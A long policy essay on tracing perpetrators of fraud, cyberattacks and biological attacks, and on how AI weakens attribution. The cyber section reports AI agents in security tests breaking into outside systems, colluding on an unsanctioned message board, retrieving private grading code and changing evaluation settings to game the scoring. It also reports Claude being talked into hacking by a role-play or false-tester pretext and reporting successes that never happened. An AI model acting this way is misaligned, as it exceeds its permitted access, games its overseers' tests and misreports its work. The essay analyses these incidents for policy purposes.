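In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious at first, but joined a video call and saw what looked like the officer and several colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. When Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim, the police had made no arrests.

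The first two links held in this case, because the firm noticed the loss and the police concluded that the faces and voices were fake. But the police did not publicly identify the software or who used it. The bank accounts were a more promising lead, although such an account may belong to someone who lent or sold it, or to another victim, as in Missouri.

AI seems to have made a difference here, since the employee had doubted the message until the call. Even so, Arup and its bank had simple ways to stop the fraud without controlling the AI. Arup could have required the employee to phone a known number at head office before paying, and the bank could have held a series of large transfers to unfamiliar accounts. A model restriction would have had to keep face-swapping software from people willing to spend weeks preparing a $25 million crime.

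### How much AI adds to ordinary fraud

Fraud was growing long before AI could hold a conversation. Recorded fraud in England and Wales has almost tripled since the year to March 2013. The Prince Group compounds suggest that some fraudsters would manage without AI. Prosecutors say the group used hundreds of captive workers to write to victims, so a language model would mainly have saved it labour. A lone swindler with poor English would gain much more from one.

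In a rough comparison using the FBI's figures, complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,000 for the rest. Much of this gap exists because complaints that mention AI are more often about investment fraud, where losses are large anyway. The gap is different within each type of fraud.

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Average loss if AI mentioned | Average loss if not |
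|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Romance and family emergency | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Technical support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. The average loss from this type of fraud is much higher in the 135 complaints that mention AI, but a few very large cases could explain the difference. For romance and technical support scams, the average loss is lower when the complaint mentions AI. These averages cannot establish AI's effect on losses, because fraudsters may use AI on different victims, and the complaints that do not mention AI must include some frauds that used it.

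Trends over time don't clearly show AI's effect either. Losses to business email compromise rose by only 3 per cent between 2023 and 2025, although a language model can easily write a convincing email from a supplier. Investment fraud losses rose by 89 per cent over the same period, from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion, but complaints that mention AI account for only $632 million of the 2025 total. AI's main contribution may be to increase the volume of fraud, which averages and trends also miss. The FBI says AI lets fraudsters quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. This would increase the number of victims rather than the loss per victim.

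### Making banks repay victims

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer. The duty covers payments between British accounts by individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to close accounts that criminals use. In the first year, victims got back £173 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost to frauds the scheme covered.

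This is a far better result than the charge rate, and it does not depend on finding the fraudster. If Margaret had lived in London and paid by an ordinary transfer, her bank would probably have had to refund her, minus an excess of up to £100. In the United States she has no general right to a refund because she authorised the payment herself.

The 88 per cent figure measures compensation, not how much fraud the duty prevented. It also leaves out a lot of fraud. The figures imply that victims lost about £197 million in a full year to frauds the scheme covers. But according to the Home Office, criminals stole at least £629 million in the first half of 2025. Of that, £372 million was unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, which other rules cover. The remaining £257 million or so, lost in six months, is more than the scheme's total for twelve. The scheme excludes payments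 abroad, for example, and money that victims first move to their own cryptocurrency accounts. It would also exclude a firm as large as Arup.

### What Britain asks of other companies

The *Fraud Strategy* commits more than £250 million over three years and says that enforcement against perpetrators will not by itself prevent widespread online fraud. It places duties and expectations on several industries whose services fraudsters need.

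| Who has to act | What they have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone companies | Trace suspicious calls, share intelligence and upgrade networks | Voluntary charter, signed November 2025 |
| Suppliers of British phone numbers | Possibly check customers' identities more strictly | Call for evidence planned for 2026 |
| Online platforms | Prevent and remove fraudulent posts by users | In force since March 2025 |
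| Designated large platforms and search engines | Keep fraudulent paid advertisements from users | Expected in 2027 |
| Cryptocurrency firms | Obtain authorisation from the financial regulator | From October 2027 |

Platforms that break their duties risk fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A new Online Crime Centre, with £31 million of funding, is meant to help banks, phone companies and platforms block numbers, freeze accounts and take down websites sooner by combining their data with police intelligence. The government also wants a central register of who holds each British phone number. The register could make it easier to trace Margaret's caller if he used a British number, whether or not he used AI.

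The strategy relies mainly on detection to counter deepfakes. The government is developing a framework for recognising synthetic audio and forged documents, and in January 2026 it hosted a challenge for technical experts to work on the problem. Detectors could help a bank spot a fake face during an identity check, but they will sometimes be wrong.

Criminals also adapt to these measures. When banks introduced one-time passcodes, fraudsters talked victims into revealing them or took over their phone numbers. When phone companies filtered text messages, fraudsters changed the format of their messages. Controls on intermediaries therefore face the same objection as controls on models, that determined users will find a way around them. But a fraudster who switches models still needs a way to get paid.

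### Rules for banks or rules for models

The difficulty of tracing fraudsters is a stronger reason to impose duties on banks than to restrict models. A bank can stop or refund a payment without knowing who the fraudster is. It also often has better grounds for suspicion than an AI provider, because a fraudster asking a model for a letter looks much like an honest user.

The balance between restricting models and checking payments depends on how much fraud relies on AI. If a restriction on models prevented a quarter of the losses in complaints that mention AI, it would save $223 million a year. Payment checks would save as much by preventing 1.1 per cent of all reported losses. If AI were behind ten times as much fraud as victims notice, the checks would have to prevent 10.7 per cent. Both figures overstate the restriction's benefit, because they assume that fraudsters who lost access to AI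 would give up.

Banks are less useful against cryptocurrency fraud, which accounts for $659 million of the $893 million in losses from reports that mention AI. A victim's bank may see only a transfer to a well-known exchange, and nobody can recall the coins once they leave it. Duties on exchanges could fill part of this gap, but not when the exchange is in a country that does not enforce them.

Voice cloning may also justify a narrow duty on AI companies. A company that clones voices knows when a customer uploads a recording, and it could ask for proof that the speaker consents. Most honest customers could provide that easily. The check would probably deter some casual fraudsters, though not those who run open-weight models at home.

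## Cyberattacks

Investigators can try to trace a fraudster through the payment, but a spy who copies files from a government network leaves no payment to follow. In that case, investigators have to start with what the intruder left on the victim's computers. These traces rarely identify anyone by themselves, and a careful intruder can plant false ones.

### Three levels of evidence

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty at three levels, not as a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Conclusions tend to become less certain as investigators move from the technical level to the strategic one.

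| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How did the intruder get in, and what happened next? | Malicious files, network addresses, working hours, language settings, mistakes |
| Operational | What kind of operation was it, and who could have carried it out? | The skill and preparation it took, links to earlier campaigns, inside knowledge, political events at the time |
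| Strategic | Who was responsible, and why? | The damage done or intended, who stood to gain, intelligence such as intercepted calls |

Much technical evidence comes from attackers' habits. They reuse servers and code to save effort, which can connect one intrusion to another, and many keep regular hours. When American prosecutors indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, they noted that the officers' control system was active during business hours in Shanghai and went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Language can also help identify attackers. The security company Kaspersky suspected Spanish speakers of writing a spying program called Careto because it contained slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are both easy to fake.

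At the operational level, analysts ask who was capable of the attack. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, required detailed knowledge of the plant and tests on centrifuges of the same model. Few governments, and probably no private group, could have done that.

Files on a computer seldom reveal a motive, so strategic conclusions depend more on other sources. In the Moonlight Maze intrusions of the late 1990s, hackers stole data from the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies. Investigators combined the computer evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private companies lack most of these sources, so there is strong reason to expect states with capable intelligence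 agencies to attribute attacks better.

Investigators can sometimes link an attack to an organisation by identifying one person. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, used registration data to connect an intruder's nickname, "cpyy", to a man called Chen Ping. Hartley then used photographs from a folder named "office" in Chen's online album to locate a Shanghai building that housed a unit of the Chinese army.

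Rid and Buchanan conclude that investigators have long been attributing cyberattacks successfully. But their examples come almost entirely from reports that security companies chose to publish, and a company has little reason to publish a case it could not solve. The most convincing evidence usually came from an attacker's mistake. The examples therefore show that attribution is possible, but they don't establish how often it succeeds.

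### The false trail in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, a program called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers that supported the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers used North Korean internet addresses and hid a forged clue in the program itself.

Programs built with Microsoft's standard tools usually contain a "Rich header", a hidden list of the tools that produced them. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component exactly matched one in a program by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Kaspersky's researchers wrote on the company's site, Securelist, that they did not trust the match, because the header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software, but the component contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The component also referred to a Windows file that did not yet exist at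 the time of version 6. Someone must have copied the header from a Lazarus program.

Kaspersky found another copy of the component with a header that looked genuine, so the attackers seem to have forgotten to forge that one. The copy was apparently built within two hours of the attack on some of the Olympic hotels.

Other clues pointed to other countries. SecurityWeek reported that Kaspersky had found signs of a Russian group, while Intezer, which specialises in recognising reused code, had found links to China. Cisco's security research group, Talos, pointed out that shared code is weak evidence. Two groups can take code from the same source, or one can copy another's code to mislead investigators.

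Exposing the forgery weakened the case against North Korea but did not identify the forger. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, a grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020, 32 months after the attack. The grand jury accused two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. An indictment is only an accusation, but American officials were confident enough to say, in a statement quoted by SecureWorld, that the attempt to blame North Korea had failed.

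Edwards (2017) writes that cyberattacks are hard to trace because attackers can copy, alter, create or delete digital records, but that disguising an attack completely is also hard. A forger has to make every detail consistent, and investigators with enough time may find one that isn't. A government that had to respond within days might not have enough time.

### What AI changes

AI weakens several of these clues. When a model writes the code, the names, comments and phrasing reflect the model's style more than the attacker's. An analyst might still recognise which model wrote it, but any of that model's users could be the attacker. False clues could also become easier to plant, since an attacker who knows no Korean can ask the model for comments in Korean.

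AI could also undermine the reasoning that worked for Stuxnet. If one person with an AI model can do what used to take a team, a large operation no longer implies a large organisation, and the list of suspects grows.

An attacker who uses a commercial model leaves evidence with the provider that earlier intruders did not. Investigators used to infer an intruder's aims from the commands run on the victim's machines, but an attacker may state those aims outright when instructing a model. The provider also knows when the attacker worked and from which account. Victims still need a way to find the right session, such as the canary procedure, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no such record.

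### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

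The operators built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then scanned networks, wrote code to exploit their weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Claude also reported having passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

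Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report contains no evidence for that conclusion. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The operators' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence he could not disclose. China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

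The office hours are the weakest part of this evidence. Anyone can deliberately work those hours, and Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia share China's time zone. The pattern was visible only because people still had to approve the main steps, so a more independent agent might not leave one. The overlap with earlier groups' infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check it without the details.

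Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are the network addresses and file signatures that help other defenders look for the same intruder. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That helps the recipients defend themselves, but it gives the public no more reason to believe the attribution. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details helps defenders, makes the attribution more credible, and lets outsiders improve on the first analysis.

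Other critics questioned how much AI had contributed and whether the story made sense. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done. Klein estimated that without AI the work would have taken a team of about ten. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice, instead of building its own. She guessed that the hackers wanted to be seen. The choice of model could also cast doubt on whether the hackers worked for the Chinese state, though Anthropic's undisclosed evidence may resolve that doubt.

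The investigation was unusual because it began with the provider, Anthropic, which already had the accounts and the proof that AI was involved, and worked outward to the victims. But to link the accounts to a government, Anthropic needed the same kinds of evidence that investigators have used for decades.

Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and informed the authorities. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify, but no charges or sanctions against the hackers appear to have followed.

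### The breach of Mexican government networks

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used AI to break into at least nine Mexican public bodies. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), the Israeli company Gambit Security found the attacker's conversations with Claude exposed online. Gambit reported that the attacker stole 195 million citizen records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total presumably includes duplicates or old records.

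The conversations are unusually direct evidence of AI's part in the attack. Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, quotes an account in which the user wrote in Spanish and asked Claude to act as an elite hacker. Claude warned of malicious intent at first, but eventually complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, which suggests that, unlike in the espionage case, the provider needed an outsider to alert it. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports that the attacker used Claude for about a month and analysed the stolen data with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the evidence was split between two providers.

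Basic facts about the attack remain uncertain. Security Affairs, writing before Gambit's full technical report, counted ten agencies and a financial institution as victims. Expert Insights describes a lone hacker, and Live Science "a small group of individuals". Mexico's tax authority, its electoral institute and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached their systems, according to Rankiteo's *Monterrey Water Utility and Civil Registry of Mexico*. Jalisco acknowledged an intrusion but said it affected only federal systems. The conversations with Claude are not enough to settle the dispute, because Claude sometimes reports successes that never happened, as it did in the espionage campaign.

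Nobody has publicly named the attacker. The attacker wrote in Spanish, which narrows the search very little. The only known sanction is a ban on the attacker's accounts. If Gambit is right that one person did this, an analyst who reasoned from the scale of the theft would have wrongly looked for a well-funded team.

Investigators have stopped at a similar point in other cases. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* mentions Amazon's finding that a "Russian-speaking" attacker used commercial AI to breach more than 600 devices in over 55 countries. Vicens and Baptista (2026), in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, describe a "suspected Russia-linked" spying campaign against Ukraine. Such labels can help defenders decide what to look for, but a prosecutor could not charge anyone based on them.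 The published cases also don't show how often providers trace an attack even this far. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the Ukrainian case, presents its examples as the most notable, not as typical misuse.

### When the intruder is a developer's own agent

OpenAI, not a criminal or foreign state, was running the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It was using them in a cybersecurity test and believed that they were isolated. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

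Once Hugging Face and OpenAI had connected their investigations, it was clear whom to hold accountable. OpenAI is a known company subject to American courts, and California sued it in November.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four smaller incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide their actions.

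Concealment matters because the developer's records are the main evidence. OpenAI's agents came closer to interfering with such evidence. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five of them ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An agent that could also alter its logs would be much harder to trace, even for its own developer.

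In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic then reported more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam, so the police had no apparent harm to investigate and no reason to suspect an AI company. Anthropic itself connected the tip to Claude. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times (October 2026).

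Tracing failed at different steps here than in the espionage and Mexican cases. The responsible company was easy to identify and reach, but someone first had to notice the act and connect it to that company's model. Requiring developers to monitor their agents and report intrusions would address this directly, and regulators would know whom to inspect. The weakness of this requirement is that the company under suspicion also holds most of the evidence.

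### How often hackers face arrest

*To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the American think tank Third Way, gives the best-known estimate of the enforcement rate. It puts the rate at 0.31 per cent, or about three arrests for every 1,000 reported incidents.

To get this figure, they added up American arrests for computer crime in 2016. State and local police reported 581 and the Secret Service 251. The FBI no longer published a separate number, so they assumed it had made between 49 and 105 arrests, as in the two previous years. They give the total as 871 to 927, although these numbers add up to between 881 and 937. They then divided the total by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received that year.

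The addition error barely changes the result, which depends heavily on which complaints are used as the denominator. Most of the arrests were for hacking, while the complaints cover many kinds of online crime. The table shows the corrected total divided by each of four possible denominators, all based on figures in the paper.

| Incidents counted | Number in 2016 | Arrests per 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|
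| Complaints of data breach, ransomware or malware only | 33,029 | 2.7–2.8 |
| Complaints that Third Way regards as serious breaches or attempts | 193,700 | 0.45–0.48 |
| All complaints | 298,728 | 0.29–0.31 |
| All crimes, if victims report only 15 per cent | about 2 million | 0.04–0.05 |

The estimate has other weaknesses. The state and local figure includes only the 6,849 agencies that reported, so it understates the rate. One arrest can also account for hundreds of incidents. But an arrest may not lead to a conviction, and the FBI secured only nine convictions in 2016 from cases it developed from these complaints. Even the highest rate in the table is far below the 18 per cent of property crimes and 46 per cent of violent crimes that American police cleared that year, though clearance rates count solved cases rather than arrests.

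Newer figures do not suggest a dramatic improvement. The FBI received more than three times as many complaints in 2025 as in 2016, so police would have had to make about 3,000 arrests to keep the rate at 0.3 per cent. The FBI's report for 2025 has no comparable national total of arrests.

Indictments and sanctions are separate measures of enforcement from arrests, and combining the counts would be misleading. The indictment of the six Russian officers named them and described what each had allegedly done, which is more than most arrests for petty hacking achieve. But an indictment does not bring suspects to court if they stay in Russia.

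### Naming a state and deterring it

Public naming can disrupt an operation. Rid and Buchanan write that the people behind Careto dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. When the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in February 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for nearly 160. Other groups moved and carried on, such as the operators of the NetTraveler campaign, who transferred their control servers to Hong Kong.

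These reactions show that attackers dislike exposure, but an attacker who changes servers has not given up spying. Similarly, charging one of the six Russian officers did not stop the group's campaign. American prosecutors charged Anatoliy Kovalev in 2018 over interference in the 2016 elections, but according to the later indictment, the group's attacks continued until at least October 2019. The earlier charge may still have discouraged some attacks that nobody knows about.

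Better attribution makes punishment more likely only if the victim's government is willing to act on it, and the punishment deters a state only if it outweighs what the state gains. The six officers faced up to 27 years in prison for wire fraud alone, but a long sentence does little to deter someone whose government ordered the crime and will not hand them over. Rid and Buchanan foresaw that states might stop fearing being caught if they faced no consequences.

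A government could punish the state itself more heavily, through economic sanctions or retaliation. It would need to be confident in the attribution and would often have to convince allies, which can mean revealing how it knows. The evidence that Klein withheld may have been enough for Anthropic to ban accounts, but other governments would have little reason to sanction China without seeing it.

Better tracing would therefore help most against attackers like the one in Mexico, whom police might arrest if they could identify them. With state attackers, the obstacle comes after they are identified. Keeping capable models away from state hackers would avoid that obstacle, but, as Saade's question implies, states are also the attackers best able to build their own models.

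## Biological attacks

Most disease outbreaks, unlike computer intrusions, have no culprit, so doctors and health officials have to suspect an attack before anyone can look for the attacker. Investigators then have to determine whether someone caused the outbreak deliberately, where the organism came from, and who released it. They can answer one of these questions but not the others.

### Three outbreaks

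In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. Because such an illness does not in itself suggest a crime, investigators took time to recognise the poisonings as deliberate. According to *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (Nielsen and Voigt, 2018), the breakthrough came from an informant inside the cult. Scientists then found that the outbreak strain matched a culture from the cult's secret laboratory in its resistance to antibiotics, its metabolism and the small rings of DNA it carried. The strain had come from a commercial supplier, and investigators found an invoice at the cult's compound.

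The laboratory work confirmed the informant's account, but it could hardly have started without that account, because nobody would have known which tube to test.

The anthrax letters of 2001 were easier to recognise as an attack. Between 4 October and 20 November, 22 people in the United States developed anthrax and five died. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the case began as a public health inquiry and passed to the FBI once officials suspected a deliberate act and found letters containing the bacteria.

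Finding the source took much longer. The investigation lasted nearly ten years and cost about $100 million. Scientists found four genetic mutations in the anthrax from the letters and developed a test for each. The FBI then collected samples of the same strain, Ames, and tested them for the mutations. Federal News Network's *One year after FBI closes Ivins case, doubts still linger* describes how this led to a flask labelled RMR-1029 at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher who controlled the flask, had made and sent the letters alone. Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan (2011), in *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11*, reported that he maintained his innocence until his suicide in 2008. Because of his death, no court tested the case against him.

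A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the committee agreed the letters contained the Ames strain, but found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The flask was not the immediate source, because someone must have grown the bacteria at least once more before posting them. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the committee also thought the FBI had not fully explored other explanations for the genetic similarities. The committee did not accept the Justice Department's inference that the sender "must have possessed significant technical skill". The FBI had never determined how the sender prepared the spores, so the committee saw no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time required.

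Alice Gast, who chaired the committee, called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The FBI replied that it had also relied on traditional detective work. The committee could not judge that work because its remit excluded fingerprints, handwriting and the FBI's behavioural analysis. Its finding therefore does not clear Ivins. Investigators can use a genetic match to identify a flask, but everyone with access to it remains a possible suspect.

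The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved, and the main dispute is over whether the virus passed to people from an animal or escaped from a laboratory. More than five years after the first cases, the Belfer Center's *Securing the Biotechnology Frontier* (2025) described the debate over a laboratory leak as "ongoing". Evidence that might settle the dispute, such as early patient samples and laboratory records, would be in China, where foreign investigators have no power to demand it. A law against biological weapons would not cover an accidental leak, although a duty to run laboratories safely might.

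| Outbreak | Was it deliberate? | Where did the organism come from? | Who released it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon salmonella, 1984 | Yes, but recognised only after a delay | A strain from a commercial supplier, grown in the cult's laboratory | Members of the cult |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Yes, as the letters made plain | Probably descended from an army flask | Ivins, according to the FBI; no trial |
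| COVID-19 | The main dispute is between natural spread and an accident | Unresolved | Nobody, if the virus spread naturally |

In 2018, Nielsen and Voigt counted only two confirmed attacks with biological weapons within the United States, the Oregon attack and the anthrax letters. Investigators named someone in both, but two cases are too few to estimate how often investigators would succeed. Bidwell and Bhatt, in *Use of Attribution and Forensic Science in Addressing Biological Weapon Threats*, nevertheless describe deterrence through attribution as the US government's main policy tool against such weapons.

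### Recognising a laboratory's habits in DNA

Neither American attack used an engineered organism. If a future attacker did use one, the changes to its DNA might contain clues about who made them. Biologists can usually achieve the same result in several ways, because they can choose among different genetic switches to turn a gene on, different DNA sequences that encode the same protein, and different methods of joining DNA, which leave different traces. Training, habit and the materials already in the lab all influence these choices. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* calls the combination of choices a "methodological signature".

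Genetic engineering attribution uses software to recognise such signatures. Researchers have mostly developed it on plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Addgene, a non-profit repository, stores plasmids from laboratories around the world and sends copies to other scientists. Its records link each DNA sequence to the laboratory that deposited it, so researchers can train and test a classifier like this:

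1. They set some of the plasmids aside for testing.
2. They give the classifier the remaining sequences with the laboratories' names, and it learns which patterns tend to go with which laboratory.
3. They give it the test sequences without the names.
4. For each sequence, it scores every laboratory and ranks them from most to least likely.
5. The researchers count how often the right laboratory comes first, or among the first ten.

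Nielsen and Voigt used a neural network to identify which laboratory a plasmid came from. They started with 42,364 plasmids from 2,230 laboratories and excluded laboratories with fewer than nine plasmids, which left 827. The network ranked the right laboratory first 48 per cent of the time, compared with about one in 800 for a random guess. Some plasmids had a single stretch of DNA that identified the laboratory, but for most the network relied on a combination of features that were each common elsewhere.

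In *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020) used a larger Addgene collection and added six simple facts about each plasmid, such as the antibiotics it gave resistance to. They never split plasmids derived from one another between the training and test data, because that would have made the task too easy. Their data then became the basis of the Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge, a public competition that 299 teams entered in 2020. In *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022) reported the results and found that averaging the predictions of the four winning entries did slightly better than any one of them.

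| Classifier | Categories to choose from | Right one ranked first | Right one in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 827 | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 1,314 | 70% | 85% |
| Best competition entry | 1,314 | 82% | 95% |
| Four winning entries combined | 1,314 | 83% | 95% |

Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021), in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, ranked the right laboratory first 76 per cent of the time by matching stretches of DNA directly. Their program can show which stretches produced each match, and an expert witness could explain these to a court more easily than a neural network's score. Camargo and Soares (2021), in *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, trained a classifier on only a tenth of the sequences, and it still placed the right laboratory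 in its top ten 76 per cent of the time.

A ranking can also help to clear people. With the combined competition entries, an investigator who kept only the 177 highest-ranked categories would exclude the right one in only about one in a hundred cases. That would remove 87 per cent of the candidates from the inquiry, at least for plasmids like those in the test.

### Why a ranked laboratory is not a culprit

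A classifier can identify only the laboratories it was trained on. The competition grouped every laboratory with fewer than ten plasmids into one category, "Unknown Engineered", which made up 7.5 per cent of the sequences. Many teams included this category among their ten guesses far more often than it was correct. This raised their scores only slightly, and the guess is of little use to an investigator because the category covers more than two thousand small laboratories. Someone working in secret would probably have deposited no plasmids, and so would not appear in the training data.

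Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance that the culprit's laboratory is in the database. Even if the classifier did as well on a real attack as on the test, the first name on its list would be right only about 25 per cent of the time (0.30 × 0.82). The full list of ten would include the right laboratory about 28 per cent of the time, so in most cases all ten laboratories would be innocent.

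The classifier may assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Alley and colleagues adjusted theirs until its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average. For three of the four winning competition entries, the average gap was 23.5 points. Crook and colleagues therefore trust the order of the rankings more than the probabilities attached to them. Even a well-adjusted classifier is reliable only for cases that resemble its training data. Crook and colleagues describe Addgene's tidy collection of similar plasmids as a highly simplified version of the real problem. An attack would be more likely to involve a bacterium or a virus than a plasmid.

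A correct match can also point to the wrong people. Scientists share plasmids through Addgene, so a laboratory's signature can appear in work it had no part in. Nielsen and Voigt compare this to finding a Duracell battery in a bomb, which would not mean that a Duracell employee built the bomb. The battery might still help police find where the bomber shopped. Similarly, a match could lead investigators to people who ordered material from a laboratory or trained there.

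Alley and colleagues also tried to predict the country of origin, which could help when the laboratory is not in the database. A simple model distinguished American plasmids from foreign ones about 84 per cent of the time, and named the right country for 76 per cent of the foreign ones. An error rate of about one in four may be acceptable for deciding which country's police to contact first, but it would be reckless to retaliate against a foreign state on that evidence. The data came disproportionately from the United States, and the model did worse for countries with few deposits.

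### How AI-designed DNA could weaken the signature

AI can now design genetic sequences, and Guerra (2026) notes in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have used it to produce novel viruses. If a program makes the choices a biologist used to make, the signature in the DNA may reveal the program and not the person. Two strangers using the same program could produce similar DNA, just as two hackers using the same language model could produce similar code. Nielsen and Voigt also foresaw that generative models could learn to fool a classifier.

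Some of the evidence might survive. Different design programs already leave slightly different patterns, so investigators could perhaps identify the program and ask its provider for records. Nielsen and Voigt expected computer-aided designs to look less and less like natural DNA, which would make it easier to show that someone had engineered an organism. AI could therefore help investigators recognise an attack while making it harder to identify the attacker, though this has not yet been tested in a real case.

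As with cyberattacks, AI may increase the number of suspects. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving more people capabilities that only state programmes used to have. An investigator who once had to consider a few governments might then have to consider thousands of trained individuals.

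### The trail at the DNA supplier

A DNA supplier's order records can provide better evidence than a classifier. Many biologists order synthetic DNA made to their specifications. A supplier that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. It can refuse a suspicious order, and it also has a record of the customer, the sequence and the date, which investigators can search after an attack. A matching order would give them a customer's name, whereas a design signature gives them only a list of laboratories.

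The United States made screening voluntary in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how screening later became a condition of federal research funding, and how its status became uncertain in 2025, when a new executive order required agencies to revise or replace the rules. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening and record-keeping.

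On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a replacement policy. It takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* sets out its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA).
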